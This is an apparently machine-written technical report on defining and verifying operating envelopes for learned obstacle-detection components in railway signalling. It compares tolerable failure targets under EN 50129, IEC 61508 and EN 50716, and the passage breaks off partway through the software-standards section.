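# Defining and verifying the operating envelope of machine-learning components in safety-critical railway signalling

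## Railway signalling, learned components and the two parts of an operating envelope

Railway signalling is the equipment and rules that keep trains from colliding with each other and from running over points (the movable parts of a junction) that are set the wrong way. Trains need it because they cannot steer and because steel wheels brake weakly on steel rails, so a fast train needs far more distance to stop than its driver can see ahead. Engineers have traditionally built signalling from parts whose every response they could write down in advance, first levers, then relays, then software. Suppliers now propose to add software that learns its behaviour from data. The usual example is a neural network that finds people in camera images. Before a railway relies on such a learned component, someone has to state the conditions in which the railway may use it and how wrong it may be in those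 conditions, and then show that both statements hold. These two statements make up the component's operating envelope.

### How signalling keeps trains apart

The basic way to keep trains apart is to divide the line into sections, called blocks, and admit one train to each block at a time. In Germany the leading train often has to cover five or seven kilometres before the next can follow, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland (2019), the programme for digitising the country's railway. At stations and junctions, the logic that controls routes is called an interlocking. Before it opens a route, it checks that no other train occupies the route, that the points are correctly set and locked, and that no conflicting route is open. Only after those checks can a train receive a movement authority, which is permission to run up to a stated place.

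On older lines, coloured lights beside the track convey that permission. The European Train Control System (ETCS), Europe's common signalling standard, can send it by radio instead. Deutsche Bahn's *S-Bahn Hamburg rollt digitalisiert* (2018) describes how this works on a pilot line in Hamburg. Balises, transponders between the rails, give the train its position. The train reports that position to an ETCS centre, which sends back the movement authority and track data. One onboard computer then supervises the train while another drives it.

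The supervising computer performs automatic train protection (ATP), braking the train if it would otherwise exceed its permitted speed or distance. A train at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, and ATP must intervene before that distance exceeds what remains of the movement authority. If b is 0.7 metres per second squared, a round figure for illustration, and we ignore reaction times and safety margins, the train needs about 1,400 metres to stop from 160 km/h and about 90 metres from 40 km/h.

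The driving computer performs automatic train operation (ATO). It accelerates, coasts and brakes to follow the timetable within the limits that ATP enforces, so a driving error by ATO leads to braking rather than a collision with another train. The grade of automation (GoA) describes how much of the driver's job the equipment takes over. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* summarises the grades as follows.

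| Grade | Division of work |
|---|---|
| GoA 0 | A driver runs the train on sight, without automation |
| GoA 1 | A driver starts, drives and stops the train and controls the doors; equipment helps in a few situations, such as braking |
| GoA 2 | The train runs itself between start and stop; a driver initiates departure and operates the doors |
| GoA 3 | No driver; an attendant operates the doors and can take over the driving |
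| GoA 4 | No staff on board; a control centre can intervene |

The step from GoA 2 to GoA 3 is large because it removes the driver, who up to then watches the track for obstacles. Interlocking and ATP deal with trains, routes and speeds, and neither can detect a person, a fallen tree or a car on the rails. Above GoA 2, something else has to detect these obstacles, at least on any line that people can walk onto.

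All of this equipment follows the fail-safe principle, which means that when it detects a fault, it goes to a safe state, usually a red signal or a stopped train. In a track circuit, for example, a current through the rails holds up a relay. A train entering the section short-circuits the rails, so the relay drops and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a flat battery also makes the relay drop, so the most common failures stop traffic without endangering anyone. But the principle depends on faults being detectable, and faults in learned components can be hard to detect.

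### How a learned component is made, and why correct code is not enough

*Artificial intelligence* (2023), a discussion note by the French rail safety authority (EPSF), gives the clearest railway account of the difference. EPSF states in the foreword that it has no expertise in machine learning. The note is useful less for its technical detail than for showing what an authorising body would want explained.

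In conventional software, people write the rules. If the rules are complete, and the programmers have coded them correctly and the computer executes them correctly, the result agrees with expectations. In a learned component people write only the general form of the calculation, which contains many adjustable numbers, the parameters. An algorithm then sets the parameters from examples. In supervised learning, the kind EPSF considers for perception tasks, each example carries a label with the expected answer, such as an image of a signal together with the words "path clear". The algorithm computes an answer, compares it with the label and, where the two differ, changes the parameters. Over N examples it tries to make the average error small:

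(1/N) · Σ L( f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, θ the set of parameters, f the network's calculation and L a measure of how far the network's output is from the label. In service, the component applies f to new images using the learned values of θ. EPSF wants those values frozen from commissioning and the input data recorded, so that investigators can replay an incident and get the same output.

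A component can misread signals even if the programmer implements f correctly, because the parameters θ can be wrong. EPSF describes the task as drawing a boundary between all images of a clear signal and all other images. The true boundary is unknown, and the learned one may differ from it for three reasons that a code review does not detect. The chosen form of network may be unable to follow the true boundary exactly. The training images may leave out situations that occur on the railway, so that the boundary there is guesswork. The training algorithm may also settle on a local minimum, a set of parameters that is better than its near neighbours when a better one exists elsewhere.

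The fail-safe principle does not by itself catch missed detections. A network that misses a person on the track produces the same output as it would for an empty track, so no relay drops. Sometimes designers can turn a miss into a detectable fault. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes a simulated train that recognises lineside signals with a trained detector. The controller has a map of the signals, and it stops the train if the detector finds none at an expected position. This remedy cannot work for trespassers, because their positions cannot be mapped in advance.

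The same simulation also showed the effect of detecting stop signals that were not there. Without known signal positions or a further check on each detection, the detector reported so many of these that the train always halted before the first one and made no progress, so it was safe in 100 per cent of cases. With signal positions known, the train was safe in 63.0 to 82.8 per cent of cases, depending on the controller variant. A train that does not move can therefore meet a requirement that covers only dangerous errors.

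### Where learning is proposed, and where it is not

The proposals concentrate on perception tasks, where the inputs vary too much for anyone to write complete rules. The main one is detecting obstacles. Another is reading trackside signals and signs, which matters most on lines without ETCS, where only a coloured light conveys the movement authority. A component might also check a level crossing for a vehicle or person left between the barriers, or help locate the train by recognising features along the line.

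Conventional logic normally handles interlocking, issues movement authorities and supervises braking. The rules for these functions are finite and already written down, so learning them from data would add uncertainty and bring little benefit. EPSF similarly examines learned components that supply information to a conventional program, which then decides, and sets aside those that make the safety decision on their own as needing more study.

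Who acts on the output matters just as much. A component is directly involved in safety when no person routinely checks its output before the train or the signal responds, as when a driverless train reads a lineside signal. It is advisory when a person decides, as in EPSF's example of a system that analyses rails for cracks and suggests maintenance. The advisory role is much safer for false alarms, provided the person has other means of checking. This advantage largely disappears for misses, because a maintenance engineer has no report to question when the system fails to detect a crack.

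### The two parts of an operating envelope

EPSF's note first requires an applicant to be able to demonstrate a level of accuracy for each output within a given scope of use, a form of requirement that recurs throughout this field. The scope of use and the accuracy are the two parts of the envelope. The scope covers the maximum speed, the limits on daylight and weather, and any constraints that the supplier passes on to the operator or maintainer. Engineers record most of it as an operational design domain (ODD). EPSF counts an output as accurate only if it is correct and arrives in time to be useful, and it asks for a maximum probability of any erroneous output that could lead to a hazard. That maximum depends on the tolerable hazard rate of the whole system and the safety integrity level (SIL, a grade of required confidence) of the function.

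In symbols, the claim for a component has the form

P( dangerous error | conditions in C ) ≤ ε

where C is the set of permitted conditions and ε the limit on behaviour. Neither half means anything alone. An error rate measured in daylight says nothing about fog, and a list of permitted weather contains no promise about errors.

Train positioning illustrates both parts of an operating envelope without involving a learned component. Between balises, a train can estimate how far it has travelled by counting wheel rotations. Wheels slip, so the estimate drifts, and each balise corrects it. To use invented figures, a specification might permit the function on lines with a balise at least every 1,000 metres and at speeds up to 160 km/h, and require the reported position to be within 10 metres of the true one. The spacing and speed limits belong to C. The 10-metre limit bounds the function's behaviour,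 and ATP has to allow for that error when it calculates where to brake. If a balise is missing, the train is outside the permitted conditions and should be restricted. An error of 15 metres with every balise in place means that the function has failed even though the conditions were met.

*Siemens delivers first Nordic ATO over ETCS mainline trial in Finland* (Higgins, 2026) reports that, in a GoA 2 trial on a 19-kilometre section, a train under ETCS supervision stopped with an accuracy of 30 to 80 centimetres from speeds of up to 100 km/h. These measurements from one train on one line do not yet establish a limit for an operating envelope, which would have to specify an accuracy that holds for every stop under the permitted conditions.

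For a learned component, the second part requires care in deciding which errors count. EPSF imagines an obstacle detector that classifies what lies ahead as no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train makes an emergency stop for a human, an animal, a tree or a rock. For smoke, it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, since stopping beside a fire could set the train alight. Mistaking a rock for a tree is harmless because the train brakes either way. The safety demonstration needs accuracy figures only for the outputs "no obstacle" and "smoke", because the train would not brake for a person misclassified as either. Developers of image classifiers commonly quote an overall accuracy score, which would combine these errors with the harmless ones.

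### Where practice stands

The first driverless metro opened in Lille in 1983, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe and driverless public transport*. DLR, the German Aerospace Center, notes that GoA 4 trains have run for years in closed systems such as the Nuremberg metro, while main-line railways still face regulatory hurdles. In February 2026 the Danish State Railways ordered 226 GoA 4 trains for the Copenhagen S-Bane, which Stadler (2026), one of the two suppliers, calls the world's largest open railway system with that grade of automation.

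ARTE, a German research project that ended in March 2025, is probably the furthest published step on an ordinary regional line. Kapp, in *Automatisiert fahrende Regionalzüge in Niedersachsen*, the final report of Alstom's signalling company, describes a 20-year-old diesel train that drove itself at GoA 3 on the public line between Northeim and Bodenfelde, following lineside light signals. Kapp does not state whether the signal recogniser was a trained network. The project tested obstacle detection only on a test track at Salzgitter, with a model of a bull. Kapp gives 2032 as the current target for publishing European interoperability rules for GoA 3 and 4 on main lines.

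The most recent demonstration is AutomatedTrain, in which Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and other partners equipped a Mireo regional train to travel without a driver from its depot to its first station and back for stabling. The public presentation took place on 8 September 2026 at a rail facility in Berlin-Spandau, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* states that the train prepares and tests itself, detects obstacles on the way, and enters a safe state if any malfunction occurs.

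Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025) lists a maximum speed of 40 km/h, no passengers, no level crossings, and full ETCS supervision, so the obstacle detector did not need to detect other trains. The partners planned no safety-relevant function based on machine learning, citing current standards. The system reacted in the same way to anything on the track, without classifying it, and after a stop a person in the control centre decided what happened next. The demonstration therefore supports driverless movement at low speed with conventional detection, but provides no evidence that a learned component can perform a safety function, and none about operation at line speed or in passenger service.

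Accounts of where the train ran also differ. Euronews' *Neues Projekt von Siemens* (2026) reported a first fully automated run in an open rail system. Siemens claims the project proves that such runs are feasible on open networks, but does not say that this run took place on one. Siemens Mobility's *AutomatedTrain* had announced that the driverless runs would take place at the company's own test centre at Wegberg-Wildenrath. A second train, in the Stuttgart S-Bahn network, would carry the obstacle detector in shadow mode, recording its results without controlling anything. The company's narrower account is the more reliable one.

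In the safe.trAIn project, 17 partners led by Siemens AG (RailTarget lists the consortium) studied how to argue that learned obstacle detection is safe, a question that AutomatedTrain left out. The project ran from 1 January 2022 to 31 March 2025 (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*). Its driverless regional train remained a concept, which the partners validated in a virtual test field, according to DIN, the German standards institute.

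### The running example: a person on the track

Detecting people on the track ahead of a driverless train is the task with the fullest published figures, and it also presents most of the difficulty. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) names obstacle detection as the most important safety-relevant AI subsystem of a driverless freight train. The system must find people in an image and also work out which track the train will take, because a person between the rails is an emergency while a person on a platform is normal. In safe.trAIn, a second learned component identified the track. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes it as a network that marks which parts of a camera image are track.

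Human drivers are the obvious benchmark, but until recently few measurements of their performance were public. Tagiew and Balaji (2025) regard obstacle detection as the hardest driver function to replace. Their paper, *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, reports 711 measurements from controlled experiments. They varied train speed, obstacle size, colour contrast and train protection system, and recorded the driver's reaction time and the distance to the obstacle. The detection distance needed depends on speed. On the braking figures used earlier, a detector that first reports a person at 300 metres leaves ample room to stop from 40 km/h, but a train travelling at 160 km/h would need more than a kilometre of additional distance.

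## Setting the tolerable failure rate of the function

No detector finds every person on the track, so someone has to decide how often it may miss one. This decision sets ε, the limit on dangerous errors in the operating envelope. Railway engineers derive such limits by starting from the accident they want to prevent and working towards a tolerable failure rate and a safety integrity level for one function. Two German groups have published targets for obstacle detection. The safe.trAIn project accepts a miss on one occasion in a hundred, while researchers at the University of Bremen want less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. The first target is per occasion and the second is per hour, so we cannot tell how far they disagree without knowing how each group derived its target.

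### From the hazard to the integrity level

EN 50126, the European standard on railway reliability and safety, describes the general process, and EN 50129 applies it to electronic signalling equipment. The railway normally does the first half of this process, because it knows its lines and is responsible for the risk, and the supplier does the second half.

The railway first identifies the hazard, a situation at the boundary of the system that can lead to an accident. In the running example, the hazard is that a train keeps going when a person is on the track ahead. The system could miss the person, or detect them but mistakenly locate them on the neighbouring track, or the brake command might get lost.

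The next factor is severity, which depends on what the train hits. Hitting a person usually kills only that person, but hitting a fallen tree or a lorry may derail the train and endanger everyone on board. The two cases therefore need separate analyses, and safe.trAIn defined a separate safety function for each.

The railway then sets the tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest acceptable frequency of the hazard. In its simplest form the calculation is

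THR = R / (p · n)

where R is the number of deaths per hour that the railway will accept from this hazard, p the probability that the hazard ends in an accident, and n the average number of deaths in such an accident. To take invented figures, suppose that R is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour, that half of the people concerned get clear in time, and that the others die. The THR is then 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

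The supplier divides this rate among the functions whose failure can cause the hazard. Each share is a tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR). If the failure of any one function is enough to cause the hazard, the failure rates add, so the sum of the shares must not exceed the THR. In the invented example, the supplier might allot 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to finding people, 6 × 10⁻⁸ to identifying the train's own track and 2 × 10⁻⁸ to the brake command.

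If two independent items must both fail before the hazard arises, the arithmetic is much kinder. The combined rate is then roughly

λ₁ · λ₂ · (T₁ + T₂)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the failure rates of the items and T₁ and T₂ the times it takes to notice a failed item and bring the system to a safe state. Two items that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with an hour to react to either, give a combined rate of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Signalling engineers reach very low rates with ordinary hardware in this way. The formula assumes that something notices the first failure, however, which is seldom true of a missed detection.

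Finally the supplier reads the safety integrity level (SIL) of each function from its TFFR, using the bands in EN 50129:

| SIL | TFFR per hour |
|---|---|
| 4 | from 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | from 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | from 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

In the example, finding people falls under SIL 2 and the other two functions fall under SIL 3. A rate exactly on the boundary between two SILs belongs to the lower SIL, which affects both published targets.

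These are the bands of the 2018 edition. CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, approved a new edition in April 2026. BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), the British version, lists the significant technical changes, which concern qualification tests, safety-related tools, cybersecurity, hardware insulation, and an added column for "basic integrity", the category below SIL 1. The list does not include the annex on SILs, so there is no sign that the bands have changed, and none of the listed changes concerns learned components. The draft of the new edition, reproduced in CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), still has a clause relating SIL to TFFR and an annex with a worked example of apportionment. National bodies have until 31 May 2027 to adopt the new text and until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards, so suppliers will encounter both editions for some years.

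### Why a SIL prescribes methods as well as a rate

Relays wear out at random, so no one can predict when a particular one will fail, but records from thousands of them give a failure rate per hour. A design mistake, such as a wrong line in a program, causes systematic failures. These occur whenever the conditions that trigger the mistake arise, on every train that carries the program.

Testing a thousand copies of the same program cannot reveal a mistake that the test conditions never trigger, and there is no accepted way to count undiscovered mistakes. EN 50129 therefore uses the TFFR to limit random failures and the SIL to determine how rigorously the supplier must specify, design, review and test to keep out systematic faults. BSI notes that the annex listing the techniques for this is binding. A further standard adds rules for software, which are a particular problem for learned components.

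Claiming a SIL requires following the prescribed methods as well as achieving a low enough failure rate. A supplier who measured 10⁻⁹ failures per hour but skipped those methods could not claim SIL 4.

Learned components fit this division badly. Their misses are systematic, since a network with frozen parameters makes the same mistake every time it receives the same image, on every train in the fleet. But the misses look random in service because nobody can predict which images the network will receive. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, the report that contains the Bremen target, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) therefore assign a probability to a systematic error. They assume that development to SIL 4 has removed the systematic faults from the hardware and conventional software. This leaves random hardware failure and the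 network's residual tendency to overlook certain obstacles, which they propose to estimate with statistical tests.

This is probably the only workable way to assign a failure rate to a trained detector. But the rate measures something that EN 50129 deliberately addresses through methods rather than numbers, so a supplier cannot simply use it to look up a SIL in the table.

### The three acceptance principles

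The THR calculation above started from R, the deaths per hour that the railway will accept. Regulation (EU) 402/2013, the common European method for assessing railway risks, governs how a company may justify such a choice. Tagiew and Balaji quote its three principles in their discussion of driverless trains. The company can apply a code of practice, compare its system with a similar one that already has an acceptable safety record, or estimate the risk explicitly, and it may combine these approaches.

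A code of practice has to be widely recognised in the railway sector and relevant to the hazard. Hardly any such code exists for learned obstacle detection. Peleska and colleagues point out that the EN 5012x standards do not yet cover GoA 3 or 4, and that ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets no quantitative requirements tied to SILs.

Explicit estimation is the most laborious principle, and here the regulation helps with two harmonised design targets, which it has contained in their present form since an amendment in 2015. They apply to failures of electrical, electronic and programmable systems:

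- Where a failure can credibly lead directly to a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills several, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown a failure frequency of at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour.
- Where a failure can credibly lead directly to a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the corresponding frequency is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour.

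"Directly" means that no further failure has to occur. The applicable target depends on the most credible unsafe outcome, not the worst one imaginable. As well as meeting the target, the company must control systematic failures through recognised processes suited to it. The targets apply to individual functions, and the regulation forbids using them as a safety goal for a country's whole railway.

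If a failure does not lead directly to the accident, the company may use a less demanding target if it can show that barriers outside the system make up the difference. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) applies this reasoning to automatic train operation. Failures of the functions it examines could contribute to accidents with multiple fatalities, which alone would point to the strictest target. But the functions work alongside established protection such as ATP, which the analysis takes into account before assigning a SIL.

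Much less of this credit applies to obstacle detection, because ATP cannot detect people. A fence makes the encounter rarer, and a person who hears the train may step aside, but neither stops the train. The natural design target is therefore 10⁻⁷ for a person on the track, where an accident typically kills one person, and 10⁻⁹ for a large obstacle in front of a full passenger train.

### The driver as the reference

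Comparison with a similar system is attractive because one already exists. Drivers watch the track on every ordinary train, and society accepts the resulting risk. German research has used drivers as the benchmark for some time. Rosic, Stamenkovic and colleagues describe a study, launched by the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research (DZSF) at the end of 2020, that mainly aimed to find the requirements under which automated trains are at least as safe as manually operated ones.

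The regulation sets four conditions for a reference system. It must have proved acceptably safe in use and still qualify for approval today, have similar functions and interfaces to the new system, work under similar operational conditions, and work under similar environmental conditions. Tagiew and Balaji argue that a driver can meet these conditions, since the regulation requires similar functions rather than a machine that copies the whole person. They report a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar enough to the human eye. If the inputs are not similar, the regulation requires the company to show equal safety through another reference system or another principle.

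This limits how far safe.trAIn can rely on the comparison with the driver, because its design also uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and has no counterpart in the driver's senses. On Tagiew and Balaji's reading, the comparison alone would not be enough to approve such a system, although driver performance would still be worth measuring.

The larger difficulty is that published figures for drivers vary widely depending on what they measure. safe.trAIn used a 1% probability of driver error, taken from A. Hinzen's 1993 doctoral thesis at Aachen on the influence of human error on railway safety. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accident data from an undisclosed European region, covering January 2022 to January 2024. According to that analysis, drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), but only about 12% in all conditions.

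Both figures can be right, because a driver may see a person in time to sound the horn but too late to stop. In German field experiments that Tagiew and Balaji summarise, drivers first saw a person at a median distance of 240 metres by day, or 400 metres if the person wore a safety jacket. At night the median was less than 60 metres with or without the jacket. On the braking figures used earlier, a train can stop within 240 metres from about 65 km/h and within 60 metres from about 33 km/h. At line speed, drivers prevent few collisions by watching the track, however low their error rate.

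A target of "no worse than the driver" therefore means little unless it specifies a detection distance. If any sighting counts as a success, a detector succeeds even when it reports a person 50 metres ahead of a train running at 160 km/h, which is too late to save them. If only a sighting in time to stop counts, the driver's error rate at that speed is close to 100%. safe.trAIn's wider requirements covered the distance at which the system must detect an object of a given size, brightness and reflectivity, and the 1% figure has to be read together with them.

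Better measurements of drivers exist, but they do not allow a comparison with 1%. Tagiew and Balaji published simulator experiments in which the obstacles were cubes on or beside the track. Neither the cleaned data nor the project report gives the number of cubes that drivers missed altogether, which the comparison would need. The drivers also knew that cubes would appear, and they met one every few minutes. On a real line, months may pass without an obstacle, and drivers may well become less attentive.

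### The safe.trAIn target of 1%

According to Meller and colleagues, safe.trAIn set a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a function fails when it is needed, instead of an hourly rate. Analyses had shown that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle very rarely, apparently less than once a year, and PFD is the natural measure for a function needed so seldom. The project's safety experts used event trees, which trace a hazard through each possible sequence of events to its outcomes, to derive a PFD of 1%, which the project called SIL 2.

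The project had planned to identify hazards and risks through an explicit risk analysis, but decided to derive them by comparison with the driver and to demonstrate safety under EN 61508, the European edition of the general standard IEC 61508. The event trees and Hinzen's estimate give the same figure by two routes. That agreement is reassuring only if the event trees were not built on a driver error rate of 1%. This cannot be checked from the passage that sets the target, which gives the trees' result without the frequencies on the branches.

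The SIL 2 label is harder to defend than the 1% figure. IEC 61508 has a separate scale for functions needed no more than once a year, on which SIL 1 runs from a PFD of 1% to below 10%, and SIL 2 from 0.1% to below 1%. A PFD of exactly 1% is the lowest in SIL 1, so test evidence that only just supports 1% does not support a claim of SIL 2.

EN 50129 gives its bands only as rates per hour. Its introduction, in the BSI edition, describes the railway standards as the sector's equivalent of EN 61508 and states that a system shown to comply with them needs no further evaluation against EN 61508. A project that takes its target from EN 61508 and then builds its safety case on the model of EN 50129, as safe.trAIn did, has to convert between the two scales, which requires knowing how often the demand arises.

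The frequency of encounters with people on the track depends on the line. It may differ by a factor of a hundred between a fenced route through open country and a suburban line with a popular short cut across the rails. If encounters occur more than once a year, IEC 61508 requires an hourly failure rate instead of the low-demand scale. Because the target depends on the expected number of encounters, that number belongs in the operating envelope with speed and weather.

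### Recall per encounter and recall per image

safe.trAIn linked its target to a quantity that developers of detectors already measure. Recall is the share of things to be found that the detector does find:

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

and the project set PFD = 1 − recall, so that a PFD of 1% requires a recall of 99%. The equation holds only if each item in the count is one demand, which here means one hazardous encounter between a train and a person. Developers usually count people in individual images, and a camera takes many images during one approach.

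The two counts can diverge widely. Suppose a train approaches 1,000 people in a hypothetical test. 950 of them stand in the open and appear in 100 images each, and the detector finds them in every image. The other 50 step out from behind a bridge pier and appear in only 19 images each, and the detector never finds them. The detector misses 950 of 95,950 appearances, so its recall per image is 99.0%. But it misses 50 of the 1,000 people, so its PFD is 5%, five times the target.

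The error can also go the other way. If a detector misses a person in one image out of ten, each miss is independent, and a single detection is enough to stop the train, the chance of missing that person in ten successive images is 10⁻¹⁰. Real misses are far from independent, because someone in dark clothing against a dark embankment is hard to see in the first image and in the next fifty. The PFD therefore lies somewhere between these extremes, and recall per image does not determine where.

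A usable count requires a definition of an encounter. An encounter could begin when a person enters the danger area, which Meller and colleagues define as the zone closest to the train's clearance profile or overlapping it, where any object triggers an immediate reaction. The detector succeeds if it reports the person while the train can still stop, or at least by the distance specified in the requirement. A later report counts as a miss.

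### The Bremen target of 10⁻⁷ per hour

Peleska and colleagues at Bremen consider a driverless freight train. They define the hazard as the detection module reporting "no obstacle" to the train's control kernel when an obstacle is present. Following an earlier analysis by Rangra and colleagues, they set the tolerable hazard rate (THR) at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they associate with SIL 3. Their calculations suggest that redundant cameras could meet this rate at speeds up to 120 km/h. They found no reliable published failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds.

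This target also lies on a boundary. In EN 50129, a rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ belongs to SIL 2, and SIL 3 begins just below it. The summary of the cited report refers to a rate below 10⁻⁷, which fits SIL 3. An earlier chapter places obstacle detection under SIL 4 because it supplies safety-relevant data to the kernel that performs ATP, so a reader could find two different SILs for the same module.

One argument for SIL 3 is that a freight train that hits an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would. The argument excludes trains carrying dangerous goods, which would keep a driver on board. This reasoning holds for a fallen tree, where the people at risk are on the train, but not for a person on the track, whom a freight train endangers as much as a passenger train does. The figure of 10⁻⁷ is still justified because it matches the European design target for a failure that typically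 kills one person.

The Bremen analysis also distinguishes between a single request to the detector and a sequence of requests, much like the distinction between an image and an encounter. In its example model, every request presents either an obstacle or degraded input such as dense fog. The resulting failure probability is therefore conditional on one of these situations occurring. To convert it to a rate per hour, an analyst must supply the frequency of such situations, as with a PFD.

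### What the ATO-Risk study supports

Both groups cite the same German study in support, ATO-Risk, which the DZSF commissioned to derive criteria for acceptable risk in automated driving. Meller and colleagues write that the study confirmed their SIL 2. According to Peleska and colleagues, it advocates SIL 3 as the strictest level required and describes technical and operational conditions under which a lower level might suffice.

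The accounts are compatible if safe.trAIn's regional train falls under those weaker conditions, which the study's method makes plausible. *Methods for Ensuring and Proving Functional Safety of Automatic Train Operation Systems* (Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe, 2024) says the study assesses each function either against a reference system or by explicit analysis of scenarios with a risk score matrix. The matrix sorts accidents into severity classes and gives credit for barriers, so the same function can have different requirements at different speeds or on different kinds of train. The study's planners were more cautious about the driver comparison than safe.trAIn was. They expected to need explicit analysis for most driverless hazards because they saw no codes of practice or reference systems to rely on.

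ATO-Risk gives less support to the 1% figure itself. Its terms of reference excluded safety targets for technical components, so a PFD for a particular detector has to come from safe.trAIn's own analysis. Tagiew and Balaji add that the final report tabulates human error probabilities for various cases of obstacle detection, obtained by human reliability analysis. They rank this theoretical method as the least realistic source of such figures, behind simulator studies and accident records.

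### Putting the two targets on one scale

With an assumed frequency of encounters, the two targets become comparable. If d is the number of hazardous encounters per operating hour, the rate of undetected encounters is

h = d · PFD

For illustration only, suppose a train runs 5,000 hours a year and has one hazardous encounter with a person each year. Then d is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and a PFD of 1% gives 2 × 10⁻⁶ undetected encounters per hour. A fleet of 100 such trains would fail to detect one person a year on average.

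This is 20 times the Bremen limit. To meet 10⁻⁷ on the same line, the detector would need a PFD of 0.05%, or one miss in 2,000 encounters. A PFD of 1% would also meet the limit on a line so well fenced that a train meets a person only once in 20 years. The two groups therefore disagree, but the size of the gap depends on the line, and on a different line it could disappear or widen.

The result is 2,000 times the other design target, 10⁻⁹, but that target is the wrong comparison because it applies to failures that lead directly to an accident with several deaths, and a collision with an undetected person normally causes one. The comparison also treats every undetected encounter as an accident, although some people will hear the train and step aside. If 19 out of 20 did so, the rate of fatal collisions in the example would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, but a supplier would need evidence for such a generous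 assumption. Other people will appear so close to the train that no detector could have saved them, and a careful definition of the encounter excludes these cases.

A project that uses the driver as its reference does not have to meet either design target, since these apply to explicit risk estimation. If drivers miss 1% of the people they could have stopped for, manual operation on the same line also produces 2 × 10⁻⁶ undetected encounters per hour, which the railway already accepts. The argument is valid in form, but it depends heavily on one estimate from 1993, and the supplier would have to show that the driver's 1% and the detector's 1% refer to the same distances, lighting and kind of encounter.

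## Finding what the software standards accept

Once a function has a SIL, its software must follow the development methods for that SIL. European railways take these methods from EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023). It replaced EN 50128, which covered signalling software, and EN 50657, which covered software on board trains. National bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. The methods assume that people can state in advance what each part of a program should do. This assumption does not hold for a trained detector, and a draft amendment of April 2026 does not resolve the problem. Standards from outside the railway sector do more to address learned components, and the Bremen researchers argue that one of them could fill the gap for slower trains.

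### How EN 50716 builds confidence

CENELEC concedes in its introduction to the standard that nobody knows how to prove a reasonably complex safety program free of faults. Confidence therefore has to come from how people develop it. A requirements manager turns the system requirements into software requirements, which must be complete, unambiguous and verifiable. A designer divides the software into components, each responsible for a defined subset of those requirements, and implementers write the code. Testing then proceeds from single components to the assembled software. At each phase, a verifier checks that the output fulfils what the input required. Neither the verifier nor the validator, who authorises the release, may have written the requirements, the design or the code. From SIL 1 upwards, an assessor from outside the project team judges the result.

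For traceability, developers must be able to follow each requirement to the design element that fulfils it, each design element to the code that implements it, and both requirements and design to the tests or analyses that verify them. For example, an interlocking must not open a route until its points are locked. An assessor can trace this rule to a component that checks the points, to a few lines of code, and to a test that confirms the route is refused when a point is unlocked. Developers must demonstrate that any software they cannot trace does not affect safety.

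How strictly all this applies depends on the software integrity level, which runs from Basic Integrity through SIL 1 to SIL 4. EN 50716 ranks techniques at each level. The entries that matter most for a learned component are these:

| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Testing components by running them | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
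| Static analysis (examining code without running it) | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Measured test coverage of the code | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

SIL 1 and SIL 2 have the same requirements for every technique, as do SIL 3 and SIL 4. The required software methods are therefore the same whether safe.trAIn's PFD of 1% belongs to SIL 1 or SIL 2. The Bremen target lies on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, where the requirements change.

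### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Suppose the detector must report a person lying between the rails at 300 metres in rain. The designer can trace this requirement to the network as a whole, but not to any part of it. No group of parameters handles rain or people lying down, because training adjusts all the parameters together to reduce the average error. The rule for untraceable pieces does not help either, since nobody can demonstrate that the parameters have no bearing on safety. EN 50716 allows developers to establish traceability late, for instance for software that predates the project, if they show that verification is as effective as it would have been with traceability throughout. This does not solve the problem, because a network is no easier to trace after training than before.

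Test coverage, the share of statements or branches in the code that the tests have executed, is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested. In a conventional program, an untested branch may contain a mistake. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single photograph can bring coverage close to 100%, but developers learn almost nothing from that about how the network will handle the next photograph.

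Much of the work around the network remains conventional. CENELEC's annex on machine learning separates the training data, the untrained model and the training algorithm. Developers write the untrained model and the algorithm as ordinary software and can follow EN 50716 for both. They can also follow it for the platform software that runs the trained network on the train.

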